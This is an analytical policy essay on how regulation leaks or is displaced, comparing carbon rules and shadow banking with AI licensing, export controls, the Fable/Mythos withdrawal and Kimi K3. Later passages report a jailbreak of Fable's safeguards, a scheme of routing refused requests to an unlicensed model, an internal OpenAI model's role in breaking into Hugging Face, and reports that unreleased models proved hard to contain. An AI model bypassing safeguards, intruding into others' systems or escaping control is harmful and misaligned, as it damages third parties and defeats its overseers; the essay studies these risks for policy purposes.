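Suppose the federal rule allows average emissions of 250 grams per mile, and a manufacturer sells 40 of every 100 cars in the strict states. Those states then require an average of 220 grams. The manufacturer complies there, and its national average falls below the federal limit. It can now sell larger cars in the other states, where the average can rise to 270 grams before the national average returns to 250. For this manufacturer, the state rule changes where the efficient cars are sold but not the average emissions of new cars. This is a waterbed effect of 100%,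 with the federal limit on the national average acting as the cap.

Goulder, Jacobsen and van Benthem (2012), in *Unintended consequences from nested state and federal regulations*, simulated the whole car market, including used cars. The state limits significantly reduced emissions from new cars in the fourteen states but substantially increased those from new cars in the other states and from used cars. Counting these increases about doubled the cost per tonne of avoided emissions. If the total cost is the same in both calculations, the increases offset about half of the initial reduction.

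An earlier version of the paper, *Unintended Consequences from Nested State & Federal Regulations* (Goulder, Jacobsen and van Benthem, 2009), points out that the national average also limits the benefit of new technology. If the strict states lead a manufacturer to invent a more efficient engine, the manufacturer can use it to meet the federal standard more cheaply while selling more large cars. One would normally expect such an invention to reduce emissions elsewhere too.

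State AI laws cannot currently backfire in this way because there is no federal average for them to loosen. They could only if a federal rule let a developer offset a risky model against a safe one, or if it set a national total shared by all developers, such as a tradable limit on training compute. Under such a limit, if California restricted training further, developers there would sell their unused allowances to developers in other states, and the national total would stay the same. A federal rule that required every model to pass the same test would not have this problem, because a stricter Californian test would not make the federal test any easier in Texas. A safety technique invented for California could also reduce risk everywhere.

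Differences in what state laws cover are a more immediate source of leakage between states. By the end of 2025, more than 28 states had passed some kind of AI legislation, according to eTrade for all. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares frontier AI rules up to June 2026, finds that US states and foreign governments still disagree about key definitions and whom the rules should cover. A developer could therefore place an activity under the lightest law available. This would be ordinary relocation or regulatory arbitrage, which a common federal minimum would reduce.

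### Where a model is built and where it is sold

An AI rule can apply to developers that train models in a territory or to those that offer models there. This choice determines which kind of leakage is easiest, much as it did in the two American electricity markets.

If a country regulates only training within its borders, a developer can avoid the rule by training abroad and selling the finished model to customers at home. Foreign developers can avoid it without moving. If the country regulates sales instead, a developer must comply to sell there, wherever it trains the model. But it can still sell a different version elsewhere, or stay out of the regulated market.

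The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Because the fine can be based on global turnover, a developer with a small European business has more than that business at stake. The fine is a much weaker deterrent for a company with no assets or income in Europe.

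Whether a developer will limit a safeguard to the places that require it depends on the safeguard. Some, such as age checks, content filters and labels on generated images, are easy to switch on for one country, so a developer can offer them in Europe and leave them out elsewhere at almost no cost. But once a developer has tested a model for dangerous abilities to meet European rules, it has the results for every market. If it then retrains the model to fix a problem, it would have to maintain a second version to keep offering the unfixed model elsewhere. Rules about training and testing should therefore affect models in other countries more than rules about product settings do.

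Where the harm occurs also matters. If a rule aims to protect Europeans from bad medical advice, a worse American version makes little difference to them. But restricting the European version does not stop someone in another country from using a less restricted version to plan a cyberattack on a European hospital. For harms that cross borders, shuffling can undo an AI rule just as it undoes a carbon rule.

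Lawyers call it the Brussels effect when a company applies the strictest jurisdiction's rules worldwide because separate versions would cost too much. For example, Apple recently switched all its phones to USB-C chargers after the EU required them. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold doubt that AI companies will generally do the same. They model regulation as a game in which a government makes a rule, companies comply with it, evade it or leave the market, and the government decides whether to pursue the evaders. Their article *AI regulation* (2025) describes the trade-off each government faces between arbitrage and fragmentation. If a government tolerates differences between countries' rules, companies can exploit them. If it enforces its own rules on everyone who reaches its citizens, companies may have to build separate products for each market or give some markets up.

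Lancieri and colleagues expect governments to insist on their own rules where they see strategic interests, such as computing infrastructure and training data, and to cooperate selectively elsewhere. They think governments are unlikely to harmonise their rules worldwide in the short to medium term, partly because the United States and China treat AI as a matter of national power. This forecast seems reasonable for rules on data or content but is less convincing for safety tests, where complying twice costs little if two governments accept the same results.

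### Late and missing launches in Europe

Developers have sometimes kept models out of the European market, at least for a while. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It found that 11% of releases reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, compared with 7% for the UK. Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU, the highest share of the four companies.

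The delays rarely kept the best model from Europeans. The one exception GovAI found was Claude 3 Opus, then the highest-performing model. Its web app reached the EU 71 days late, but software developers there could use the model through Anthropic's programming interface from the first day.

GovAI attributes 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases in the EU and UK mainly to regulation, and most of those to data protection law. Nine had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any of them. The researchers warned that enforcement of the Act could create barriers later (Figueiredo, 2026, *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*). The Act's duties for general-purpose models applied for only ten months of the study period, and the Commission could not yet impose penalties.

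The gap between the EU and the UK is informative because their data protection laws are broadly similar. GovAI thinks the EU had more delays because its regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. If so, some of the delay came from uncertainty, which a regulator can reduce without weakening the rule. The overall trend supports this, since delays became less common over time, and in the first five months of 2026 none of the four developers delayed or withheld a publicly released model in the EU or UK. GovAI notes that delays may also have declined because developers became more commercial and better organised. In *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026), the study's co-author John Lidiard says that policymakers should consider delayed access when they design AI rules.

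Some of the companies' explanations may be tactical. According to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), many European policymakers believe companies slow their launches to make a political point, while the companies say they are being prudent. GovAI had to infer the reasons for delays from public sources, so it may have counted some tactical delays as regulatory ones.

In June 2026, Apple said that its rebuilt assistant, Siri AI, would not be available on iPhones and iPads in the EU that year. *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (Stan, 2026) reports that Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law, and said that regulators had rejected all its proposals. It also reports that European users of Macs, watches and headsets would still get the assistant. Apple could be avoiding a real legal risk, putting pressure on the European Commission,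 or both, and it is hard to tell which. The dispute is about access for rival assistants rather than the safety of the model.

European customers lose out when a company withholds a launch, but that doesn't necessarily mean a safety rule has failed. If the product is dangerous to its users, keeping it out protects them. The rule has failed only if customers turn to something worse, or if the main danger comes from people who use the model elsewhere.

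US policy also causes delays. GovAI reports that US export controls caused Anthropic to withdraw two models, Fable and Mythos, and suggests that American national security concerns may now be a bigger barrier to European access than European regulation.

### Can AI companies leave?

Companies have also warned that they will move altogether. In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the rules, but it has continued to release models there. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects similar warnings. OpenAI has told the US government that regulatory arbitrage will drive development to places with minimal oversight. In a survey by Tech Nation, a British start-up network, 43% of UK founders said they were actively considering moving their headquarters abroad. Anthropic warned that American developers "may be forced to relocate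 overseas", but it was asking for more electricity, not lighter safety rules.

Abiri replies that the evidence does not support these warnings' assumption that any safety rule creates a serious burden. Europe's technology sector trails America's mainly because of fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour markets, according to research by the legal scholar Anu Bradford that Abiri cites. A developer that moved to China would not escape oversight. Baidu held back its chatbot for about six months while regulators there completed a mandatory security assessment. Rules can also speed companies up. In the UK, a programme that let financial start-ups test products under supervision cut the average time to authorisation by 40%. In the United States, the median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after reforms that set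 deadlines and gave the regulator more resources.

These examples show that a well-run approval process can be quick, but they are weaker evidence about relocation. The British programme was an optional service for selected companies, and American drug reviews became faster compared with an older system, not with having no review. Abiri also accepts that badly designed rules can be expensive, and cites an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act raised US banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. The carbon studies support Abiri's broader point more directly, since they found that existing production moved little when costs were modest. But they also found that investment moved, which Abiri's argument does not address.

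Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the president could, without asking Congress, stop the largest American developers from moving abroad. Advanced chips fall under export controls, which apply even when a company ships its own chips abroad. The president can also declare a threat from abroad and use emergency economic powers to block payments and transfers of property, including a model's parameters, in any transaction with a foreign interest.

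A company that left its chips behind and started again abroad could have trouble replacing them. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have almost all of their AI data centres in the United States, and Washington could press chip makers everywhere to refuse new orders by threatening their access to American equipment and software. The company would also lose American investors and any bank that wants to do business in the United States. It could hardly leave in secret, because Redwood Research notes that a leading developer would need to move millions of chips, whereas smugglers often move them in batches of a few thousand.

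This makes relocation a poor threat against a federal safety law, provided that the government wants to keep the company. An administration that disliked the law might relax it instead. The argument also applies only to a few developers, and only to moves out of the US. A company can move from California to Texas without permission, and a founder who has not yet bought any chips can start in Singapore. American companies can also build some of their new data centres abroad while keeping their headquarters at home. Redwood Research expects the government to resist a gradual move as well, but a gradual move is harder to detect than a sudden departure, and companies will have ordinary commercial reasons for some of it.

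### Chinese developers and overseas data centres

US chip export controls provide an observed case of AI activity moving to avoid a rule. Their aim is to limit China's access to advanced computing power, but for years they mainly controlled where the chips went. A developer doesn't need to own a chip or have it nearby. It can rent computing time in a data centre in another country and send instructions over the internet. Abiri lists such cloud workarounds among Chinese companies' responses to the controls, along with stockpiling chips and speeding up domestic chip development. (Nvidia also redesigned chips to fit the limits, which is a response to a threshold.)

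The controls kept the chips out of China, but some of the computing they were meant to prevent took place elsewhere. The customer, a Chinese developer, moved its training runs abroad and kept its staff and business in China.

As Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026), the US government responded by extending its licence requirement, from 19 November, to advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. California made a similar correction by charging electricity importers as well as its own power plants. In both cases, the regulator began to consider whom the equipment served as well as where it was.

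Overseas computing seems to have mattered a lot to at least one developer. The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026) that Moonshot, a leading Chinese lab, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. The report relies on unnamed sources and describes a forecast, so it does not measure displacement. Estimating displacement would require knowing how much computing Chinese developers rented abroad and how much of it they would have done in China without the controls.

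The new rule has been in force for only about two weeks, so it is too early to judge. The carbon cases suggest how companies might respond next. A Chinese developer could split its work among several data centres so that none supplies a significant amount, or rent through a company in a third country. A data centre operator could also shuffle its resources by reserving its American chips for other customers and serving Chinese ones with chips the rule does not cover. Shuffling would still reduce Chinese developers' access to the best chips, which is the purpose of the rule.

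### Border adjustments and market access

The usual remedy for carbon leakage is a border adjustment. An importer pays roughly the carbon price a domestic producer would have paid, so foreign rivals gain no cost advantage in the home market. In the models Chen and colleagues reviewed, border adjustments lowered predicted leakage by about 8 percentage points, compared with an average of 27%, so they help but are far from a complete solution. They don't help domestic companies that compete in other countries, and they can encourage shuffling, in which foreign producers send their cleanest goods to the country that charges for emissions.

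For AI safety, the closest equivalent is a condition on market access. Nobody can calculate a fee for the risk in an imported model, but a government can require foreign and domestic developers to pass the same tests before they sell to its citizens. The EU already has the legal means to do this. Such a condition removes the advantage that developers abroad would otherwise have in the regulated market, and with it much of the reason to relocate. It is easiest to enforce against a company that runs its model as a paid online service, because the company needs customers and payments. It is much harder to enforce when people can download an open-weight model from abroad and run it themselves.

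Designers of these rules can learn from California's default value. Suppose a company sells an application in the EU without saying which model it uses. If the regulator assumes that an unidentified model carries average risk, companies with riskier models have a reason not to identify them. If it assumes the worst until the company provides evidence, companies with safer models have a reason to identify them. However, a small company might be unable to obtain that evidence even when its model is safe.

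Governments can also lower the cost of staying. California gives free permits to industries that face outside competition, and some carbon markets subsidise companies according to their output. In the models, such subsidies reduced leakage by 6.5 points, though the estimate was not statistically significant. An AI regulator could offer free testing or guarantee a quick decision. Without relaxing the safety requirement, either would give developers less reason to leave.

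The most effective remedy in the carbon models is to bring more countries under the rule. Predicted leakage falls by 4.7 percentage points for every additional 10% of global emissions that a carbon market covers. In one model that Chen and colleagues cite, leakage through lost competitiveness falls from 28% to 3% if China joins the EU's efforts. Advanced AI development is concentrated in a few countries, above all the United States and China, so an agreement among only a few countries could cover most of it. But those two countries are the least willing to let a rival inspect their models, and if an agreement excluded either one, developers there would be free to expand.

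## Licences and the firms outside them

A firm can operate in a country without being covered by its licensing rules. Licensed firms pay to meet the conditions of their licence, while unlicensed firms avoid that cost if they can sell something similar that the law treats as a different activity.

Many licences also bring a privilege, which gives firms a reason to stay licensed. An American bank needs a charter to take deposits, which are a cheap source of money because the government insures them. Suppose that deposits save a bank $10 a year on a loan and that complying with bank rules costs $6. The charter is then worth $4 per loan. If the cost of compliance rises to $12, a lender without a charter has the advantage. A licence to release an AI model offers no comparable privilege, because it only gives a developer access to customers it would have had if no licence were required. How many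 developers get a licence therefore depends almost entirely on how hard it is to operate without one.

### Mortgage lenders without a bank charter

The best measurements come from the US mortgage market. A company that takes no deposits can make home loans without a bank charter. Economists call such companies shadow banks, though they operate openly. One of them, Quicken Loans, was the country's third-largest mortgage lender in 2015.

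Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018) found in *Fintech, regulatory arbitrage, and the rise of shadow banks* that shadow banks' share of new mortgages rose from roughly 30% to 50% between 2007 and 2015. Among loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, which serves less creditworthy borrowers, their share rose from about 45% to 75%.

Regulation is an obvious explanation, but online lending was improving in the same years. To separate the two, Buchak and colleagues used four increases in regulatory burden that affected some banks much more than others:

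- New international rules tightened capital requirements, which make banks fund part of their lending with shareholders' money.
- The same rules limited how far banks could count mortgage servicing rights (the right to collect a borrower's payments for a fee) towards that capital.
- Lawsuits over conduct before and during the financial crisis fell mainly on the lenders that had survived it, and most of those were banks.
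- The government closed the Office of Thrift Supervision, a regulator with a reputation for being lax, and stricter agencies took over its banks.

Counties have different mixes of banks, so each burden affected some counties more than others. Where local banks were more exposed, they cut their lending and shadow banks gained market share, and the timing matched the changes in regulation. A nationwide improvement in lenders' websites could not produce this pattern. Another local problem might, such as a severe housing crash that also weakened the banks, but it would have to coincide with four different burdens.

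The shadow banks only partly filled the gaps, so the displacement rate was below 100%. To separate the causes of the growth, Buchak and colleagues built a model in which lenders differ in regulatory burden, convenience and cost. In the model, regulation accounts for about 60% of the growth and technology for about 30%, or roughly 12 and 6 points of a 20-percentage-point rise. These shares depend on assumptions about how borrowers choose a lender, so they are less reliable than the county comparisons.

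Shadow banks gained customers mainly for reasons other than price. Those with ordinary loan officers charged slightly less than banks, but the online lenders charged a premium of 0.14 to 0.16 percentage points and still grew fast, apparently because borrowers valued the convenience. An AI developer outside a licensing system could likewise gain customers without charging less, for instance by refusing fewer requests.

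### Where the substitution stopped

A shadow bank has no deposits, so it has to sell its loans quickly to fund new ones. Banks kept 30 to 50% of the mortgages they made, while shadow banks kept at most 7.5%. Private buyers had largely disappeared in the financial crisis, so shadow banks relied on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy ordinary mortgages. By 2015, nearly 80% of the online lenders' loans had some form of government guarantee.

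In a later paper, *Beyond the Balance Sheet Model of Banking*, the same four economists found that this dependence limits how far shadow banks can replace banks. Shadow banks replaced banks in making loans that are easy to sell, but not loans that the lender has to keep. Banks still made most of the mortgages that were too large for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy.

Regulators made lending more expensive for banks, while government guarantees supported the competitors those regulators did not cover. The government could also influence shadow banks without licensing them, by setting conditions on the loans it guaranteed. Anyone designing an AI licence could similarly ask which services unlicensed developers cannot do without and who controls those services.

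### How risk returned to the banks

A licensed firm can also move business elsewhere on paper while keeping the risk. Before the financial crisis, banks set up shell companies called conduits, which bought mortgages and other loans and paid for them by selling short-term debt to investors. Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without Risk Transfer*, studied conduits that held $1.3 trillion of assets.

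A bank that kept $100 million of ordinary business loans on its own books generally needed about $8 million of capital. It could move the loans off its books by selling them to a conduit, but investors would lend to the conduit cheaply only if someone promised to repay them, so the bank gave a guarantee. Banks worded most of these guarantees as promises to provide cash if the conduit could not renew its debt, not to cover bad loans. American rules required at most a tenth as much capital for such a promise, or $800,000 here. In practice it also protected investors against most losses, because the bank had to pay before the loans formally defaulted.

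In August 2007 investors stopped renewing the debt, and the banks had to honour their guarantees. Acharya and colleagues found that the losses stayed with the banks rather than the outside investors. The rule had therefore reduced the capital behind the loans without moving the risk. They also found that banks with less capital had made more use of the cheaper guarantees, and that banks with more exposure to conduits had lower stock returns when the crisis began.

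No documented AI case matches this, but two arrangements could have a similar effect. A large technology company might need approval for its own models while its cloud business rents out unlicensed ones. If criminals used a rented model to attack the company's other cloud customers, the licensed company would bear part of the damage. Alternatively, a customer might use an approved model for most of a task, send any requests that model refuses to an unlicensed one, and feed the answers back. The approved model would then help cause harm that its safety tests never covered. A regulator that examined only the approved model would miss both risks, much as bank regulators underestimated the guarantees.

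### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

No US federal statute requires a licence to release an AI model, but in June 2026 the government imposed a licence on one company by other means.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations for cyber defence. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

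Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report, and on 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an order. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to either model. This included foreign employees at its American offices. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

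Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argued that the bypass was narrow and that other public models could find the same flaws. It added that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic's other models stayed online.

The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it exempted a list of trusted organisations from needing a licence for Mythos. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that losing the models had weakened American allies' cyber capabilities. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models. Access returned the next day, although at first only approved American organisations regained access to Mythos.

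The US lifted its curbs on the models subject to conditions. In a letter described in Reuters' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but refused more harmless programming requests.

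### Approval without a licensing law

The executive order behind the voluntary review framework came ten days before the withdrawal. It said it did not authorise mandatory licensing, and it gave the government a much shorter period of early access than the 90 days in an earlier draft. Lawfare still reported a concern that voluntary review could become licensing in practice.

The concern looked justified within weeks. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, although it had planned an open launch. A report on 8 July said the administration had given the company "the green light" for a wider release. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, although no single step created one.

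The think tank is a critic of the administration, and the same person wrote its article and the October Lawfare analysis making the same case, so they count as one opinion. But others reached a similar view independently. In *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, Transformer called the order against Anthropic "an arbitrary, post-hoc system". OpenAI's behaviour also fits the description. A company that has just seen its rival lose two products will hesitate to refuse a request, regardless of the order's wording on volunteering. Nobody has observed a developer refusing and releasing anyway, so the penalty for doing so is unknown.

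Unlike applicants for a bank charter, developers cannot look up the requirements. The administration finished its framework in early August but had not published it by mid-October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear even which models the framework covered. A developer that does not know whether it needs approval may delay a harmless model or release a dangerous one. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, head of the export control agency, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the June order and had not needed to.

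The order's legal basis is also uncertain. Export controls normally apply when a company sends goods, software or technical information abroad. Someone who types a question into Fable receives an answer but never sees the model's parameters or source code. According to Mayer Brown, the agency had treated remote use of software as outside its rules in three published opinions, and Congress was considering a bill to let it regulate such use. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that existing rules do not treat the mere possibility of extracting a technology as a transfer of it. On that basis, it disputes the government's likely argument that foreign developers can copy a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training their own model on the answers. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing in part that the order exceeded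 the government's powers.

The order's narrow reach matters more for displacement than its legality does. The letter applied to one company and named two models. OpenAI's models stayed on the market. Chinese models did too, because an export control restricts what leaves the United States, not what enters it. Isaac Harris of the Frontier Security Institute told Reuters it was unclear how the administration would treat Chinese models in the American market that were equally dangerous and had weaker safeguards.

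### Kimi K3 and the missing usage data

The question became more pressing on 17 July, when the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot described it as the largest open-weight model in the world, with performance close to Fable's. The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026) pointed out that the launch came a month after the American withdrawal. Chang's *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* (2026) reports that Moonshot published the weights on 27 July. Anyone with enough hardware could then run the model.

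The dates don't support reading the two events as displacement. Training a model of this size takes months, so Moonshot must have begun long before 12 June. Fable had also been back for more than two weeks when K3 appeared, so nobody could have switched to K3 during the suspension.

Customers could have switched to other models, but no published usage figures seem to show whether they did. The most convenient substitutes were probably Anthropic's own older models, which customers could select without changing supplier, followed by OpenAI's models. Both companies were American and already cooperating with the government. If most customers chose these models, little business moved to less careful developers.

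Even good data would be hard to interpret. Fable had been on sale for only three days before it disappeared, so there is hardly any normal use to compare with. Its price was also about to change. MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026) reports that subscribers could use it at no extra charge until 22 June and would then have to buy credits. A useful study would need daily usage data for each model from a service that sells access to many developers' models, and would compare customers who had tried Fable with similar customers who had not.

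The withdrawal may also have given businesses that lost a tool overnight a reason to keep a second supplier, an effect that daily usage would not show. A downloaded open-weight model is the only kind that a government order cannot switch off remotely, so such a business might use Fable for years while keeping K3 ready. A 19-day interruption could therefore displace little usage at the time but make users much more likely to switch during the next one.

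### What keeps customers from switching

A gap in ability is the most direct limit on substitution. The gap between K3 and Fable seems small on general tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5* reports that outside tests largely confirmed Moonshot's results, but Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) cautions that early benchmarks can overstate how reliably a model performs in real work. Anthropic said at the end of June that no other model matched Mythos in offensive cybersecurity. A licence for Mythos therefore restricts something customers could not easily buy elsewhere, whereas one for Fable mostly restricts ordinary coding and office work, for which there are several alternatives.

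Price was no obstacle to switching, since Moonshot charged $3 per million tokens (pieces of words) of input and $15 per million of output, against $10 and $50 for Fable. Hardware is more of an obstacle, but mainly for people who want to run K3 themselves. Even at half a byte per parameter, its weights take up 1.4 terabytes, nearly 90 times the memory of an ordinary 16-gigabyte laptop, so most users would have to rent the model from a cloud company.

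Publishing the weights makes it easier for rivals to expand, which raises leakage in the formula given earlier. A developer that keeps its weights private can serve only as many new customers as its own chips allow. Once the weights are public, any cloud company with spare chips, including those in the United States, can offer the model. The shortage of chips in China then matters much less to an American customer.

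Security rules and a lack of trust keep many organisations from switching, regardless of price. A bank or hospital may be unable to send confidential data to a service in China. Running the weights in an American data centre solves that problem, but the customer still doesn't know how Moonshot trained the model or whether it has hidden weaknesses. The Decoder also reports that K3 made up facts more often than its predecessor. These concerns matter much more to companies with reputations and legal duties than to a criminal who wants help with an attack. Such companies could therefore be the least likely to switch, though they are also the customers a safety regulator worries about least.

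### Licensing the activity

Regulators can respond to displacement by applying a rule to an activity rather than to a type of firm. American mortgage regulation does both. Bank capital requirements do not apply to a shadow bank like Quicken, but since January 2014 lenders of every kind have generally had to check that a borrower can afford to repay. A borrower who fails that check at a bank gains nothing by going to a shadow bank that applies it properly.

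*Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) similarly proposes mandatory safety testing for all AI models, Chinese or not. An article in Tech Policy Press likewise opposes banning open-weight models but argues that their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level. Under such a rule, customers could not escape the safety requirement just by choosing another supplier.

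Like any condition on market access, such a rule is hard to enforce once a developer has published a model's weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work at the right chokepoints. For a model as large as K3, one chokepoint could be the cloud company that hosts it. Few users can run K3 without renting hardware, so a duty to host only tested models would reach most of them, much as conditions on Fannie Mae's purchases would have reached most shadow banks. The duty would reach fewer users as models small enough to run on private machines became more capable.

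Politicians in Washington have considered blunter measures. Lawfare reports a push to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and the treasury secretary said that sanctions were "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. Some signatories sell the chips and cloud services that open models run on, so a hosting rule would probably cost them money, though their objection may still be right.

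Restricting only American open-weight models would probably be the worst version. An article in Just Security argues that it would push users around the world towards Chinese models without slowing Chinese progress. No measured displacement rate supports this prediction. Still, the conditions for high leakage are present, since the substitutes are free to download and many governments, universities and start-ups cannot afford expensive closed models.

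The US Constitution may limit the options further. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. Courts have not settled whether a model's parameters count as speech, but Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. A duty on cloud companies might be easier to defend than a ban on publication because it regulates a commercial service, but courts have not tested that either.

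### When a weaker substitute is an improvement

A licence with high displacement can still prevent much of the harm. Suppose a licence denies a powerful model to 100 people who would have used it for cyberattacks, and 80 of them switch to an unlicensed model that lets each do only a quarter as much damage. The displacement rate is 80% measured by users but 20% measured by harm, so the licence has prevented four-fifths of the damage.

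The argument is strong for Mythos, if it was as far ahead of other models as Anthropic says, but weak for the bypass that led to the June order. Anthropic tested older and less capable models, including an earlier Kimi, and many of them could identify the same flaws as Fable. Every model it tried could write the same demonstration attack. On that evidence, an attacker who lost access to Fable lost nothing that this technique had provided. Anthropic had an interest in this result, although it reports that government researchers who tested the safeguards agreed that they were extremely strong. The government may also have feared what a better bypass would unlock, which a test of one technique cannot show.

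Moving users to a weaker model can be part of a safety system. When Fable's new filter blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and passes the request to the older Opus 4.8. Someone with a harmless question still gets an answer and has less reason to try an unlicensed competitor. A licensing authority could require developers to keep a safer model available whenever they restrict a stronger one.

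A licence can also treat users differently, which is impossible once anyone can download the weights. Defenders use the same abilities as attackers, and the June order took Mythos away from both. The exemption of 26 June partly corrected this. It returned Mythos to organisations that run and protect critical infrastructure but kept it from the public. If defenders can find and repair flaws before attackers have an equally good tool, a delay of a few weeks permanently reduces harm, even if every attacker eventually gets that tool.

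How long such a head start lasts depends on the firms outside the licence. K3's weights appeared 48 days after Fable's release, so refusing to license Fable would have kept the abilities that K3 matches from the public only for that long. After that, the refusal would mostly have sent customers to Moonshot. The head start could be much longer for the cyber abilities specific to Mythos. This favours licences that cover specific dangerous abilities and that the authority reviews whenever a comparable model becomes freely available.

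Anthropic supports a legal power to block unsafe releases if the process is transparent and applies equally to all leading developers. The company has a commercial reason to ask for equal treatment, which would protect it from competitors that avoid the cost of complying. But there is also a safety reason, because a licence prevents more harm when fewer capable developers are outside it.

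## Release rules and models kept for internal use

A licence requirement for releasing a model does not restrict how the developer uses it internally. If a developer's duties begin only when it offers a model to customers, it can postpone them by keeping the model in-house, where its staff can still use it for research and engineering. This is easier than moving abroad or restructuring the company, because the developer only has to delay release.

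How much the developer saves by waiting depends on whether it ever releases the model. If the tests and paperwork for a release cost $50 million and the developer borrows at 10% a year, a six-month delay saves about $2.5 million in interest, far less than a popular model would earn in that time. But if a better model is ready by then and the developer never releases the first one, it saves the full $50 million.

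Developers also have an incentive to keep models for internal use because chips that are not serving customers can run the developers' own experiments. A rule that makes each customer less profitable, for example by requiring expensive monitoring, could therefore lead developers to shift some chips from serving customers to research.

Internal use counts as displacement only if a release rule increases it. Developers had reasons to hold models back long before the current laws. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it in March 2023 (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*). To measure displacement, a researcher would have to show that a release rule made such periods longer or led developers to do more with their unreleased models.

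### Risks that do not depend on customers

Release rules mainly reduce misuse by the public. A criminal cannot get help with a cyberattack from a model that only the company can use. But a model kept for internal use can still be stolen, escape the company's control or speed up capability research.

A thief can copy a model's parameters as soon as they exist, and an unreleased model may be a better target than one on sale. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes the measures needed to protect such a model, including computers cut off from the internet, strict limits on access and monitoring of staff. These measures cost money and slow down the work, while competition rewards the company that uses its model first.

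The risk of losing control may even be higher inside the company. Developers often use internal "helpful-only" versions of their models that comply with any request. They may also let a model edit code, start training runs or direct other AI systems, which they would not allow a customer's chatbot to do.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's technical report, which found that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident". A rule that applied only to released models would not have covered that model, even though the incident harmed another company.

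Faster research is a less direct risk. When a developer uses its best model to build the next one, its internal decisions affect how soon more powerful systems reach everyone else. In 2025, OpenAI set goals of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. If a release rule shifted chips towards such research, it could delay one model's release but bring forward a more dangerous successor. Nobody seems to have measured whether this happens.

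Withholding a model also reduces what outsiders know about it, because users, academics and competitors cannot examine it. They quickly find faults in a public model, and the developer often fixes them.

### What developers were withholding in late 2026

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 24 November, citing more than two dozen unnamed sources, that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely, and internal tests had shown the models were difficult or impossible to contain or control. People inside and outside the companies were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some wanted training to stop altogether.

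OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and added that the company's responsibility begins in training.

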